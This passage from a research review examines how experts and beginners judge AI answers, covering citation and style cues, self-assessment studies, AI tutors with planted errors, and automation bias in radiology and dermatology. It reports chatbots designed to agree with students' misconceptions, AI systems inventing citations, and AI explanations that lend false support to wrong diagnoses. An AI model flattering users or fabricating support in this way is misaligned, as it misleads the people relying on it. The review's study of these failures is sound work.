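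The smaller numbers for the researchers are also less certain. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes, accounting for the variety of sources and the amount of content unique to each answer. They found that a typical increase in citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, and that length had no clear effect. By contrast, according to *OmniScientist* (2025), answers with more citations consistently did better in another science arena, even when they discussed each reference only briefly.

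*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), the newest of these studies, covers 137,293 votes on a French government website. It found that a typical increase in bold text raised an answer's odds of winning by 11%, greater length by 8% and a more varied vocabulary by 17%. Each effect is modest, since 11% better odds turn an even contest into a 53% chance, but adjusting for style moved 36 of the 116 AI models by ten or more places in the rankings. Arena.ai, another voting site, has shown style-adjusted rankings by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026).

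However, adjusting for style may remove some real information about quality, since a longer answer may win because it covers more. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with outside tests of ability, and the style-adjusted rankings matched the tests no better than the originals did.

### Why the cues used to work

Readers learned to use surface cues from human writing, where they are often informative. Someone who doesn't understand a subject will usually struggle to write several fluent pages about it, and someone who cites twenty relevant papers has probably read a few of them. Care and knowledge tend to go together because a writer who puts effort into one has usually put some into the other. Hedges are informative too, since a scientist who writes that a drug "may" help generally has a reason for not writing that it does.

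An AI system can write a polished page as easily when it is wrong as when it is right, so the effort of writing one no longer separates good answers from bad ones. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, ChatGPT wrote the answer first and software then searched the web for pages that matched, so even the relevant citations played no part in producing the answer.

An answer's stated confidence can also fail to match its correctness. One question that Steyvers and colleagues used was about two carts that collide and stick together, and the AI correctly answered that they then share the same velocity. When told to sound unsure, it justified the doubt by writing that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together. AI can also change how confident people's writing sounds. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) studies this by asking people which version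 of a scientific finding sounds more confident, the human original or an AI's rewording. If the rewording drops a "may", the reader loses a warning that the scientist included on purpose.

An AI's explanation may still leave out useful information about its reliability. Steyvers and colleagues found that the probabilities models assigned internally to their answers separated right answers from wrong ones at about 0.75 to 0.78, on the same scale where 0.5 is guesswork. People reading the models' ordinary explanations managed about 0.6. They did better when the researchers counted only the cases where the wording happened to match the internal probability. So developers could make stated confidence a better cue, but a reader can't tell from the wording alone whether they have.

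A surface cue might also help with one decision but not another. If better AI systems tend to write more clearly, clarity helps somewhat in choosing a system. But clarity may not help in finding that system's wrong answers if all its answers are equally clear.

### When experts don't check

Experts also use surface cues. After the exchange about the microphones, Martin-Boyle and colleagues recruited ten more scientists and engineers, with 10 to 45 years of research experience, through NASA's Langley Research Center. Each chose three of their own papers and wrote twelve questions about them. A small open-source AI model used the papers to answer the questions, and the experts gave their reactions aloud as they first read the answers.

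All ten experts compared the answers with the papers, and one wrote misleading questions to see whether the AI would go along with them. Without prompting, all ten found places where the AI had misunderstood a paper, and eight found wrong details. But only one set out to check whether the citations were correct. One expert came across a faulty citation by chance, because it had the expert's own name wrong.

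The researchers then gave the experts a list of 34 questions about possible errors. With its help, eight of them found made-up citation details, according to the paper's summary table, though its text mentions only five. The experts always used the list second, so some of the improvement may have come from rereading the answers. Still, they clearly had the knowledge to find these errors, since the AI was working from papers they had written and had in front of them. The researchers suggest that the experts were short of time and didn't know that AI systems invent citations. An author also has little reason to look up a reference to her own paper. Most of the experts read past citations in the usual format without checking them, much like the participants who never moved the mouse over a link.

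People skip checks they are able to run, as they do with the bat-and-ball problem, so it matters what prompts them to check. Higher stakes help somewhat. In the five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to mostly wrong AI advice almost stopped admitting that they didn't know an answer. Rewarding accuracy led people to ask for the advice less and get more answers right, but it only partly restored their willingness to say "I don't know".

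Thorough checking is slow and tiring. The experts at Langley found the list of 34 questions exhausting after two hours or less, and nobody could go through it for every answer in a working day. A person with time for only one or two checks will tend to choose the ones her training has taught her to think of. For these experts, those were checks of numbers, tables and equations.

Surprise can also lead a reader to question an answer, and it takes less effort than a domain check. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on an AI even when it was wrong, but that inconsistencies in the explanation could reduce this reliance. A reader may also be surprised when an answer conflicts with what they already believe. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people answered questions before seeing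 the AI's answer. When the two answers differed, the odds that a person would switch to the AI's were about 42% lower for each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale.

Errors are more likely to surprise experts, because experts have firmer expectations about what an answer should say. But surprise does not help them find errors that look correct. An expert has no reason to question an invented reference with a plausible title, journal and year, so she will probably find it only if she routinely opens references.

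## Why beginners often cannot tell good answers from bad

A beginner can check an AI's answer against the one she would have given, but this works badly if hers would have been wrong. Someone who thinks "between you and I" is correct English will write it, miss it in other people's letters, and wrongly correct a colleague who writes "between you and me". People often need the same knowledge to judge an answer as they need to give one, a problem psychologists call the double curse of incompetence.

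The idea comes from *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999), which reports four studies that tested Cornell University students on humour, logic and grammar and asked them how well they had done. Across the studies, students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd. This overestimation is known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. A less well-known part of the grammar study is more relevant to AI because the students judged other people's answers.

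### Grading other people's work

The grammar test had 20 questions. In each, students decided whether to keep an underlined phrase or replace it with one of four rewordings. A few weeks later, 17 students from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top quarter came back and graded five other students' tests, estimating how many questions each had got right. The strong students' grades had an average correlation of 0.66 with the true scores, compared with 0.37 for the weak students' grades (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). Over the five tests, the weak students' grades were off by a total of 17.4 questions and the strong students' by 9.2.

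Everyone then looked at their own test again and re-rated it. The researchers had told them that the five tests covered the same range of scores as the whole group's. The strong students saw that others had done worse than expected, and ranked themselves higher. The weak students, who had scored at the 10th percentile but placed their performance at the 61st, did not lower their ratings even after reading better work than their own.

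Some simple arithmetic shows how large the double curse could be. Suppose a grader flags every answer that differs from her own. Let p be the chance that her own answer is right, whatever answer she is grading. She flags a right answer whenever hers is wrong, so her false-alarm rate is 1 − p. She misses a wrong answer only if she has made the same mistake. If s is the chance that her wrong answer matches the wrong one in front of her, her catch rate is 1 − (1 − p)·s. Subtracting the false-alarm rate gives her discrimination:

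h − f = p − (1 − p)·s

In the grammar study, the bottom quarter got 46% of the questions right and the top quarter got 82%.

| | Bottom quarter | Top quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination if mistakes are spread evenly over the four wrong options (s = 0.25) | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Discrimination if everyone who is wrong makes the same mistake (s = 1) | −0.08 | 0.64 |

If the grader and the AI tend to make the same mistakes, as could happen when an AI repeats popular misconceptions, the weak grader flags right answers slightly more often than wrong ones. These results are not predictions, because real graders don't rely only on their own answers. But the formula shows that a beginner needs either more knowledge, which raises p, or a way of checking that doesn't depend on her own answer.

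Studies of physics students fit this account. *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?* (2023) found that students could judge ChatGPT's answers adequately within the limits of their own knowledge. Beyond those limits, they had trouble telling a complete answer from one that contained no false statement but missed the main point of the problem. In *Unreflected Acceptance* (2023), people solving physics problems with ChatGPT rated 47% of its answers as right, while expert physicists rated only about 22% as right. Even if the participants approved every right answer, more than half of those they approved were wrong. The 22% is out of date because current AI systems are much better at physics, but that improvement doesn't help readers spot the errors that remain.

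### The dispute over self-ratings

Critics think much of the Dunning-Kruger effect is a statistical artefact. Most people consider themselves a little better than average. Suppose everyone, whatever their skill, guessed that they were at the 65th percentile. The bottom quarter, whose true average is the 12.5th percentile, would overestimate themselves by 52.5 points, and the top quarter would underestimate themselves by 22.5. This looks much like the published result, even though everyone in the example has equal insight. Scientific American describes similar results, in which the lowest scorers thought they had beaten 62% of test-takers and the highest scorers 68%. According to the article, asking people to compare themselves with others greatly exaggerates how badly the weakest misjudge themselves.

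Luck adds to the problem because the lowest scorers on any test include some people who had a bad day, and their self-ratings may reflect how well they usually do. Whenever self-ratings and scores match imperfectly, people with extreme scores tend to have less extreme self-ratings. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Kruger and Dunning partly anticipated these objections. In one of their logic studies, they also asked students how many of the 20 questions they had got right, which involves no comparison with others. The bottom quarter guessed 14.2 on average but got 9.6. This weakens the better-than-average objection, but regression to the mean could still produce the gap.

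Their last study answers the objection better. They gave 140 students ten puzzles, each showing four cards and a rule. For example, the cards show A, 7, B and 4, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. The student has to say which cards to turn over to test the rule. The right choice is A and 4, because only those cards could break the rule, but many people choose A and 7. The lowest-scoring quarter of the students solved an average of 0.3 puzzles out of ten and thought they had solved 5.5.

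Half the students then spent about ten minutes reading a lesson on this kind of logic, while the others did an unrelated task. Afterwards, all of them marked each answer on their own tests right or wrong. In the bottom quarter, those who had read the lesson marked 9.3 of their ten answers accurately, compared with 3.5 for those who had not. The first group's estimate of their score fell from 5.3 to 1.0, while the second group's rose from 5.8 to 6.3. Regression to the mean can't explain this, because the scores were already fixed when the lesson began.

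The lesson improved students' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, since it led weak students to reject their answers and strong students to keep theirs. General doubt might explain the weak students' accuracy, because a weak student who marked every answer as wrong would have been accurate about 9.7 times out of ten. But it would not explain why the strong students who read the lesson, and who had got all ten right, marked 9.9 of their answers accurately.

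Someone judging an AI's answers can leave most of this dispute aside, because the objections are about how people rate themselves. The grading study compared the grades people gave other students with those students' true scores. Overrating herself doesn't by itself make a student worse at ranking five other people's tests. Luck probably made the gap in accuracy between weak and strong graders look smaller than it was, because some of the graders classed as weak had scored below their ability. But the result comes from only 36 people and only just reached statistical significance, so it is good evidence that weak performers grade worse, but not of how much worse.

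### Rating yourself when an AI has helped

When people work with an AI, rating their own performance partly means rating the AI's. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) had 246 people solve 20 logic problems from the US law-school admission test, consulting ChatGPT, running a 2024 model, at least once per problem. On average, they got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5. In earlier research by Jansen and colleagues, 3,543 people who took the same test without AI averaged 9.5. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that the ChatGPT users' general tendency to overestimate was about twice that of the earlier group.

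This suggests that AI inflates people's self-ratings more than their scores, but a second experiment casts doubt on that. It had its own comparison group without AI, and all participants could earn a small bonus for estimating their score accurately.

| | Score out of 20 | Own estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT (245 people) | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Without AI (207 people) | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

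Here, ChatGPT raised scores and estimates by about the same amount. People who used it were badly miscalibrated, but no more so than people who didn't.

Fernandes and colleagues also report that the Dunning-Kruger effect disappeared when people used ChatGPT. This is true in their model, which separates a general tendency to overestimate from the extra uncertainty that makes weak performers' self-ratings less accurate. In both experiments, that extra uncertainty was clearly present without AI and nearly absent with it. In the raw scores from the first experiment, however, the weakest group still overestimated by 4.5 points and the strongest by only 1.7. Some of that difference is unavoidable, since the strongest group had 16 right and could overestimate by at most four.

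The effect may have shrunk because ChatGPT did much of the problem-solving for both weak and strong participants. In the first experiment, 59% of participants described relying on it heavily, often pasting in the question and accepting the answer. On average, participants guessed that ChatGPT alone would have solved 17.7 problems, but it solved 13.7. They may therefore have overestimated their own scores largely because they overestimated ChatGPT's.

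In both experiments, people who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more. The correlations were only about 0.2, and people rated their own understanding, a kind of rating that the Dunning-Kruger effect calls into question. Still, it isn't surprising that technical knowledge didn't help. A user who knows how a language model works may expect it to make mistakes, but still needs to be able to reason through a logic problem to find a mistake in the answer.

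### When the AI agrees with the beginner's mistake

Many chatbots tend to agree with their users, and AI researchers call excessive agreement sycophancy. It is especially bad for beginners because it seems to confirm their misconceptions, so s in the formula rises towards 1.

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 24 students who knew basic machine learning. The students tried to fix two programs that trained AI models badly, each with four planted faults. In one program, for instance, the training data contained ten times as many examples of one category as of the other, and the program did not correct for it. Each student used two chatbots. One supported any misconception the student expressed, and the other corrected it. The researchers designed them to behave alike otherwise.

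With the agreeable chatbot, students corrected fewer of their misconceptions and their models performed worse. About 47% of their interactions showed unhelpful over-reliance, compared with 3% with the other chatbot. Yet they rated the two chatbots equally helpful and reliable, and 71% noticed no difference between them. An answer that matches what a student already believes doesn't surprise her, so nothing prompts her to check it.

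The gap would probably be smaller with ordinary chatbots. A separate AI with access to the solutions identified each student's misconceptions and passed them to both chatbots. One was therefore unusually well equipped to correct mistakes, and the other was designed to agree with them. But the students' failure to notice is harder to dismiss, because they used both versions in the same study.

### Lessons with errors in them

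People learning from a chatbot are in a particularly weak position to check it, because they need the knowledge they are trying to learn from it. In *Can learners navigate imperfect generative pedagogical chatbots* (2025), Li and colleagues built a chatbot that taught introductory statistics in an online course and, according to Stevens Institute of Technology, programmed it to make some errors. Most learners struggled to detect the errors, even though they had reading materials and could search the internet. The errors they missed harmed their learning and their confidence in their ability.

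The sources these learners needed were available, so lack of access doesn't explain the result. A learner has to suspect an answer before she checks it, and a wrong definition of a statistical term looks no more suspicious to her than a right one. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of error in AI feedback on statistics exams. Some were easy to spot, such as feedback on a table of dog and cat owners that mentioned birds and fishes. Others were wrong but convincingly worded explanations of a concept, and the researchers expect these to do more lasting harm.

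Even people who notice an error don't always report it. *Is That Clear?* (2026) describes an experiment with planted faults in an AI's responses. When the AI answered without first asking clarifying questions, participants said they had noticed the fault in 50% of faulty responses, but named it in their requests to the AI in only 38%. When they hadn't noticed the fault, they agreed with the faulty paragraph 92% of the time.

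With another group, the AI asked clarifying questions before it answered. These participants named 23% of the faults closely related to its questions and 37% of the others. They may have taken the questions, another surface cue, as a sign that the AI would get those points right.

### Errors that anyone can see

The double curse has limits. Kruger and Dunning thought it would be strongest in subjects like grammar and logic, where knowing the rules is most of the skill. By contrast, a basketball coach who can't dunk can still judge a dunk, and an art appraiser can recognise fine calligraphy without the steady hand to produce it. People also need some idea of how to answer before they can overrate themselves, so hardly anyone who speaks no Slovenian thinks they can translate Slovenian proverbs.

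Some answers are also easier to check than to produce. A beginner who can't solve a sudoku can still look for repeated digits in a finished one. The formula above doesn't apply to this kind of check, which doesn't use her own answer.

AI systems also make some mistakes on tasks that need no special knowledge. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 544 such tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. It includes only tasks where at least three of four people had solved the original version, typically in about a minute. The five best AI models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Visual mistakes, such as miscounting objects or misjudging positions, made up 73% of all the models' wrong answers. In the larger set of tasks the researchers chose from, people did best on the visual tasks, while AI models did worst on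 them.

But the study measured how well people solve the tasks, not how well they spot an AI's mistakes. In 40% of the failures the researchers examined, the AI's answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Nobody can tell at a glance whether a ring holds eleven keys or twelve, so the user would have to recount them.

She might also miscount. People got 91% of the original tasks right, while the best model got 98% of all the tasks. If their mistakes are unrelated, a person who does the task once and disagrees with that model will be right only about one time in five. A disagreement is a good reason to count again. But as AI systems improve, a beginner's first impression that one has made an obvious mistake becomes less reliable, even on tasks that anyone can do.

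### Choosing between experts

A beginner who can't judge an answer may try to judge its source. If an AI tells her that a rash is harmless and a pharmacist tells her it needs treatment, she may try to work out which of them to trust. The philosopher Alvin Goldman analysed this problem for human experts in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), asking how a layperson could have good reason to believe one expert over another without becoming an expert herself.

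One of the five kinds of evidence Goldman considers is the experts' arguments. A layperson usually lacks the knowledge to judge the premises, but she can see whether only one expert answers the other's objections. Goldman treats this as indirect evidence of who knows more. He recognises that a quick, smooth reply may reflect skill at debating, and this worry is greater with an AI that can produce a fluent reply to any objection.

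A beginner can also ask whether other experts agree. Goldman shows that the number who agree matters only if they are at least partly independent. If a guru's followers believe whatever he tells them, they will agree with him whether he is right or wrong, so their agreement adds no evidence, just as a reviewer's verdict adds none when her catch rate equals her false-alarm rate. Asking the same chatbot three times has this problem, and asking three chatbots that learned from much of the same text may have it too.

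A layperson can check an expert's credentials, which reflect the judgment of people able to assess experts, and the expert's interests, such as whether they earn money from the advice. Both are useful, but neither shows whether a particular answer is right.

Goldman thinks the best evidence may be the experts' track records. A layperson can't follow the calculation that predicts an eclipse, but she can see whether the eclipse happens. If an astronomer's predictions keep coming true, she has good reason to trust the next one. But this is outcome feedback, which AI users often don't get. Credentials can partly substitute for it, because examiners and licensing boards have seen results that the layperson hasn't.

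### What helps a beginner

The ten-minute logic lesson shows that a little of the right knowledge can be enough, at least for one kind of puzzle. Teaching people about the AI's weaknesses has had more mixed results. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham (2025) reports that people who were taught where a language model tends to fail got better at anticipating its errors, but found no such benefit in the joint accuracy of person and AI, possibly because people can suspect an answer is wrong without knowing the right one.

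Changing how the AI presents its answers can help too. *Supporting learners' use of imperfect generative pedagogical chatbots*, a follow-up to the statistics course study, found that shorter answers helped learners detect errors involving faulty logic. When the chatbot expressed uncertainty in every answer, learners adopted fewer wrong answers, even though a constant warning can't show which answers are wrong. The effects on how much they learned were mixed.

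A more promising approach is for the AI to give the case for and against several answers without recommending one. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* with 450 people in Germany, who reported illegal posts on a simulated social network. European Union law requires platforms to let users report such posts. Participants had to choose which provision of German criminal law each post broke. One group had no AI help. For the second, the AI highlighted one provision and gave a short reason. For the third, it listed arguments for and against the possible provisions without highlighting any. Each person with AI help reported two illegal posts, and the AI was wrong about one of them.

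| | One recommendation | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 46% | 74% |
| Right choice when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

Listing arguments raised accuracy by 28 percentage points when the AI was wrong, even though the AI still gave stronger arguments for the wrong provision. Listing arguments helped most when the wrong provision was close to the right one, which is when a beginner most needs help. It helped much less when the AI suggested something irrelevant, because people often rejected those suggestions anyway.

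The format probably works because it gives people alternatives they couldn't have thought of themselves. A layperson who has never read the German criminal code can't recall that incitement and hate speech are separate offences, but she can compare the two once she sees them side by side. The experiment may make this look easier than it would normally be, because many of the unlikely provisions had only weak or placeholder arguments, which could have narrowed the choice.

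Whether the list of arguments is worth using depends on how often the AI is wrong. The 4.7-point loss in accuracy when the AI was right could be chance. If it is real, it cancels the 28-point gain when the AI was wrong at an error rate e where 28·e = 4.7·(1 − e), which is about 14%. If the AI is wrong less often than that, a single recommendation would produce more right choices, and faster. Participants who saw the list chose the right law more often when the AI was wrong, but they explained why a post was illegal no better than the other groups did, so there is no sign that they understood the law better.

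## Checking AI advice in medicine

Suppose an AI marks a small bulge on an artery in a brain scan as a possible aneurysm, a weak spot in the vessel wall that can burst. A radiologist who has already read the scan can compare the mark with her own reading. If she saw nothing abnormal there, she looks again for anything that doesn't fit the AI's diagnosis. She may notice a thin artery leaving the tip of the bulge. In that case the bulge is probably an infundibulum, a usually harmless widening where one vessel branches off another.

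A clinician can check an AI's interpretation of a scan by first reading the scan herself, then comparing her reading with the AI's and looking for findings that don't fit. A patient has no first reading to compare. Orson Xu, a researcher quoted in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, says that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and tests the AI against her training, while a non-expert may use the AI's explanation to form an initial opinion.

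*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes good checking in a similar way. The doctor forms her own hypotheses before she consults the AI, treats its output as one piece of evidence, and investigates any disagreement. In the opposite pattern, she starts from the AI's answer and defers to it when she disagrees. Sánchez presents these as the two ends of a scale and does not estimate how many doctors are near either end. Reader studies, in which doctors of varying experience interpret images or case descriptions with AI advice that is sometimes wrong, give some idea of this.

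### Experience and wrong advice

In the best-known reader study, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists scored 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, using BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence that the person has or could get. The researchers simulated the AI so they could control which suggestions were wrong. When the suggestions were right, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct score 79.7% of the time and very experienced ones 82.3%. When the suggestions were wrong, these figures fell to 19.8% and 45.5%.

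The very experienced radiologists and the less experienced ones were almost equally accurate when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were much more accurate than the others, but they still erred more than half the time.

In a more recent experiment, wrong AI advice made less experienced radiology residents much less accurate but hardly affected the accuracy of advanced ones. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI's estimate of the cancer risk. Ten residents were in their first three years of training, and ten were in their fourth or fifth and had completed a placement in breast radiology. Each resident saw one of two versions of each case, either with a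 sensible estimate or with one that differed from it by 33 to 80 percentage points. The less experienced residents chose the right next step, such as a biopsy, 77.3% of the time when the estimate was sensible and 45.3% when it was wrong.

These figures also give a rough measure of discrimination, the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. Any decision that departs from the AI's advice counts as a flag, so every wrong decision is a false alarm when the AI is right, and every right decision is a catch when the AI is wrong. The last column is a minimum, because this method doesn't count a catch when a doctor rejects the AI's wrong answer but chooses a different wrong one.

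| Readers | Correct when AI right | Correct when AI wrong | Discrimination (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists, Dratsch and colleagues | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 0 |
| Very experienced radiologists, Dratsch and colleagues | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.28 |
| Early residents, Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | 77.3% | 45.3% | 0.23 |
| Advanced residents, Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | 90.7% | 89.3% | 0.80 |

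In both studies, the more experienced readers were much better at separating right advice from wrong. But the advanced residents also did far better than the very experienced radiologists in the older study, so years of practice can't be the whole explanation. The residents had an easier check because the written descriptions already listed the relevant findings, so nobody had to spot them on an image, and because the AI's errors were large. A resident who reads a textbook description of a cancer next to a low risk estimate can easily see the contradiction.

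The residents also rated their confidence in each AI estimate from 1 to 5. Advanced residents gave a median rating of 5 to correct estimates and 1 to incorrect ones, while early residents gave 4 and 3. Using only the case descriptions, the advanced residents adjusted their trust to each answer, which expertise would have to make possible if it were to replace outcome feedback. However, the patients were invented and had no outcomes. Two radiologists decided by consensus which estimates were right, so the test would not reveal an error shared by the whole profession.

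### False alarms in brain scans

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists in Munich read 20 real brain scans twice, once with a commercial AI product and once without, at least four weeks apart. Three were residents with at most a year's experience of brain imaging, three were qualified radiologists, and three were qualified brain-imaging specialists. In half the scans, the AI had marked something that was not an aneurysm, such as a looping vessel or an infundibulum.

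The researchers compared how the radiologists rated these same spots with and without the false mark. Each group gave 30 ratings.

| Readers | Rated "certainly no aneurysm" without AI | With the AI's false mark |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The inexperienced readers also recommended a follow-up MRI scan for 21 of the 30 spots, up from 9 without the AI. The very experienced readers recommended slightly fewer than before.

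But the AI also helped the inexperienced readers, who correctly identified 69% of the patients with aneurysms on their own and 100% with the AI. Their specificity, the share of patients without an aneurysm whom they correctly cleared, fell from 81% to 66%, though with so few scans that drop could be due to chance. Following the AI too readily led to some unnecessary follow-up scans, but it kept the readers from missing aneurysms, which is the more dangerous mistake.

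There were only three readers at each level, so one unusual person could have changed a group's result. The researchers also encouraged trust in the AI by first showing everyone five cases it had got right, and they asked the readers to look at its marks before the original images. The very experienced readers resisted the false marks even without first reading the scans on their own. But the researchers selected scans for the AI's false alarms, not for aneurysms it had missed. Unlike a false alarm, a missed aneurysm leaves no mark for the reader to check. Many readers assumed that the manufacturer had designed the product to miss very little, and they worried little about its omissions.

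Two of the radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up on a spot the AI had marked, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm, because of the possible legal consequences. A doctor may therefore recognize the AI's mistake and still order the same follow-up. Counting follow-up scans can thus overstate how readily experienced doctors believe the AI.

### When the AI is wrong nearly half the time

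Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested how feedback from a poor AI affects diagnosis. The participants were 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones, most of them in the United Kingdom. Radiographers take X-ray images, and some also help to interpret them. Each participant judged whether each of three arm or hand examinations, drawn from a set of 21, showed an abnormality. They saw a heat map of the areas the AI had relied on, followed by its diagnosis and percentage confidence.

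The AI had done well on its developers' test images but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations. Twelve of the 21 showed no abnormality, so a person who answered "normal" every time would have been right just as often. Seeing the AI's output generally improved accuracy, except when the AI was wrong and, among the students, when the X-ray showed an abnormality. Missing something matters most on abnormal X-rays, so this is some evidence that training helps even with an unreliable AI.

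Everyone's trust in the AI fell during the experiment, although nobody learned the correct answers. The AI was wrong 43% of the time, so they were right to trust it less. This suggests that people can become more cautious through their own checks, without outcome feedback. But students' trust fell too, and the experiment didn't include a good AI for comparison. A heat map that highlights an odd part of the wrist might also reduce trust in an accurate system.

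### The skin-disease study

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of laypeople and doctors. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* summarised it as showing that expertise works as a "firewall" against bad AI advice, but the data support that conclusion less firmly than the summary suggests.

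The study consisted of two experiments. In one, 623 people without medical training each looked at 12 photographs of moles and decided whether each showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. They had first read a short lesson on warning signs such as asymmetry and irregular borders. The AI was right about exactly 10 of each person's 12 photographs. In the other experiment, 153 primary care doctors looked at 12 photographs of various skin diseases and typed in up to three possible diagnoses for each. Here the AI was right about 79% of the time.

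Some participants saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map, a set of similar images, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. The researchers gave GPT-4V the diagnostic AI's prediction, right or wrong, and asked it to explain that diagnosis. Its explanations were therefore poor evidence of whether the diagnosis was correct.

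The laypeople's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with the AI's help. Nearly all the improvement came from recognising harmless moles, and their accuracy on melanomas hardly changed. The written explanations made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Laypeople saw | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
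| The prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| The prediction and a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

An explanation hurt people's performance more when the AI was wrong than it helped when the AI was right, but the AI was right five times out of six, so people still did better on average. If both effects stayed the same, the written explanations would do net harm once the AI was wrong more than about 39% of the time. This calculation treats every mistake as equally serious, although missing a melanoma is much worse than worrying about a harmless mole.

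One of the wrong explanations shows why laypeople found them hard to reject. The AI had labelled an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation was that one half didn't match the other. This was a plausible description of the photograph, and asymmetry was one of the warning signs in the lesson. To reject the explanation, a reader has to know that some harmless moles are asymmetrical too.

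In the paper, three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and for how much they would help with a diagnosis. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, written explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 11 points more than heat maps did, and by about 9 points more than poorly matched images. So poor explanations persuaded laypeople more in words than in pictures. Zewe reports that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic, but this evidence doesn't show that they preferred vague wording to precise wording.

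### How well the doctors resisted

Wrong advice, by contrast, barely changed the doctors' accuracy, whichever explanation they saw. Over all the photographs, whether the AI was right or wrong, a bare prediction helped them most, raising the accuracy of their first-choice diagnosis by about 26 points, compared with about 18 for a prediction with a written explanation. That difference is small enough to be due to chance.

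Xu and colleagues may be right to conclude that the doctors relied on their own expertise when the AI was wrong, but the doctors' accuracy is weak evidence for this because the task was so hard. Without the AI, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time, so bad advice could lower their accuracy by only about 11 points, compared with about 70 for the laypeople. A doctor who switched from her own wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong one would have followed bad advice without any change in her score.

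The doctors also didn't follow much of the AI's good advice. With the AI's help, their first choice was right about 33% of the time, while the AI was right about 79% of the time, so they must have put another diagnosis first in more than half of the cases where the AI was right. In about a quarter of those cases, the right diagnosis wasn't among their three choices at all. Some of their resistance to wrong advice may therefore have come from a general reluctance to change their minds rather than an ability to tell good advice from bad.

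The doctors and laypeople did different tasks, which makes comparing them risky, so the researchers also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students. They called a participant "deferential" if she never answered correctly when the AI was wrong. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points lower among doctors than among students. It was also about 7 percentage points lower among people who knew more about skin disease.

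This comparison is fairer, but the measure doesn't separate deference from ignorance. Suppose a doctor ignores the AI and gets 11.5% of cases right. The AI is wrong in two or three of her 12 cases, and the chance that she gets none of those right is about 74%. She would count as deferential without having followed the AI once. People who know more about skin disease are less likely to be labeled deferential by accident, so some of the 7-point differences could reflect better diagnosis. The same problem affects the finding that participants labeled deferential had done worse before seeing any AI advice.

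Written explanations made the doctors better at knowing when their final answer was likely to be right, even though they raised accuracy less than a bare prediction did. Without AI, the doctors' confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy (a correlation of 0.08). With the written explanations, the correlation was 0.49.

It may also matter whether doctors make their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Half of the participants did so, and the other half saw the AI's diagnosis first. Columbia DBMI describes seeing the AI's diagnosis first as a weak point in the doctors' firewall, because more of them deferred to the AI, especially when it gave written explanations. With those explanations, the share who deferred rose by 19 percentage points. But once everyone had seen both the photograph and the AI's advice, the two groups were about equally accurate. The case for diagnosing first therefore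 rests more on how doctors reason than on any gain in accuracy measured in this study.

### Experienced doctors who follow wrong advice

Other studies give less reason to rely on experience. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, had 92 radiologists score 15 pairs of mammograms with a simulated AI. The AI gave one suggestion per breast, and 8 of the 30 were wrong, usually by one step on the scoring scale. The radiologists tended to follow both correct and incorrect suggestions.

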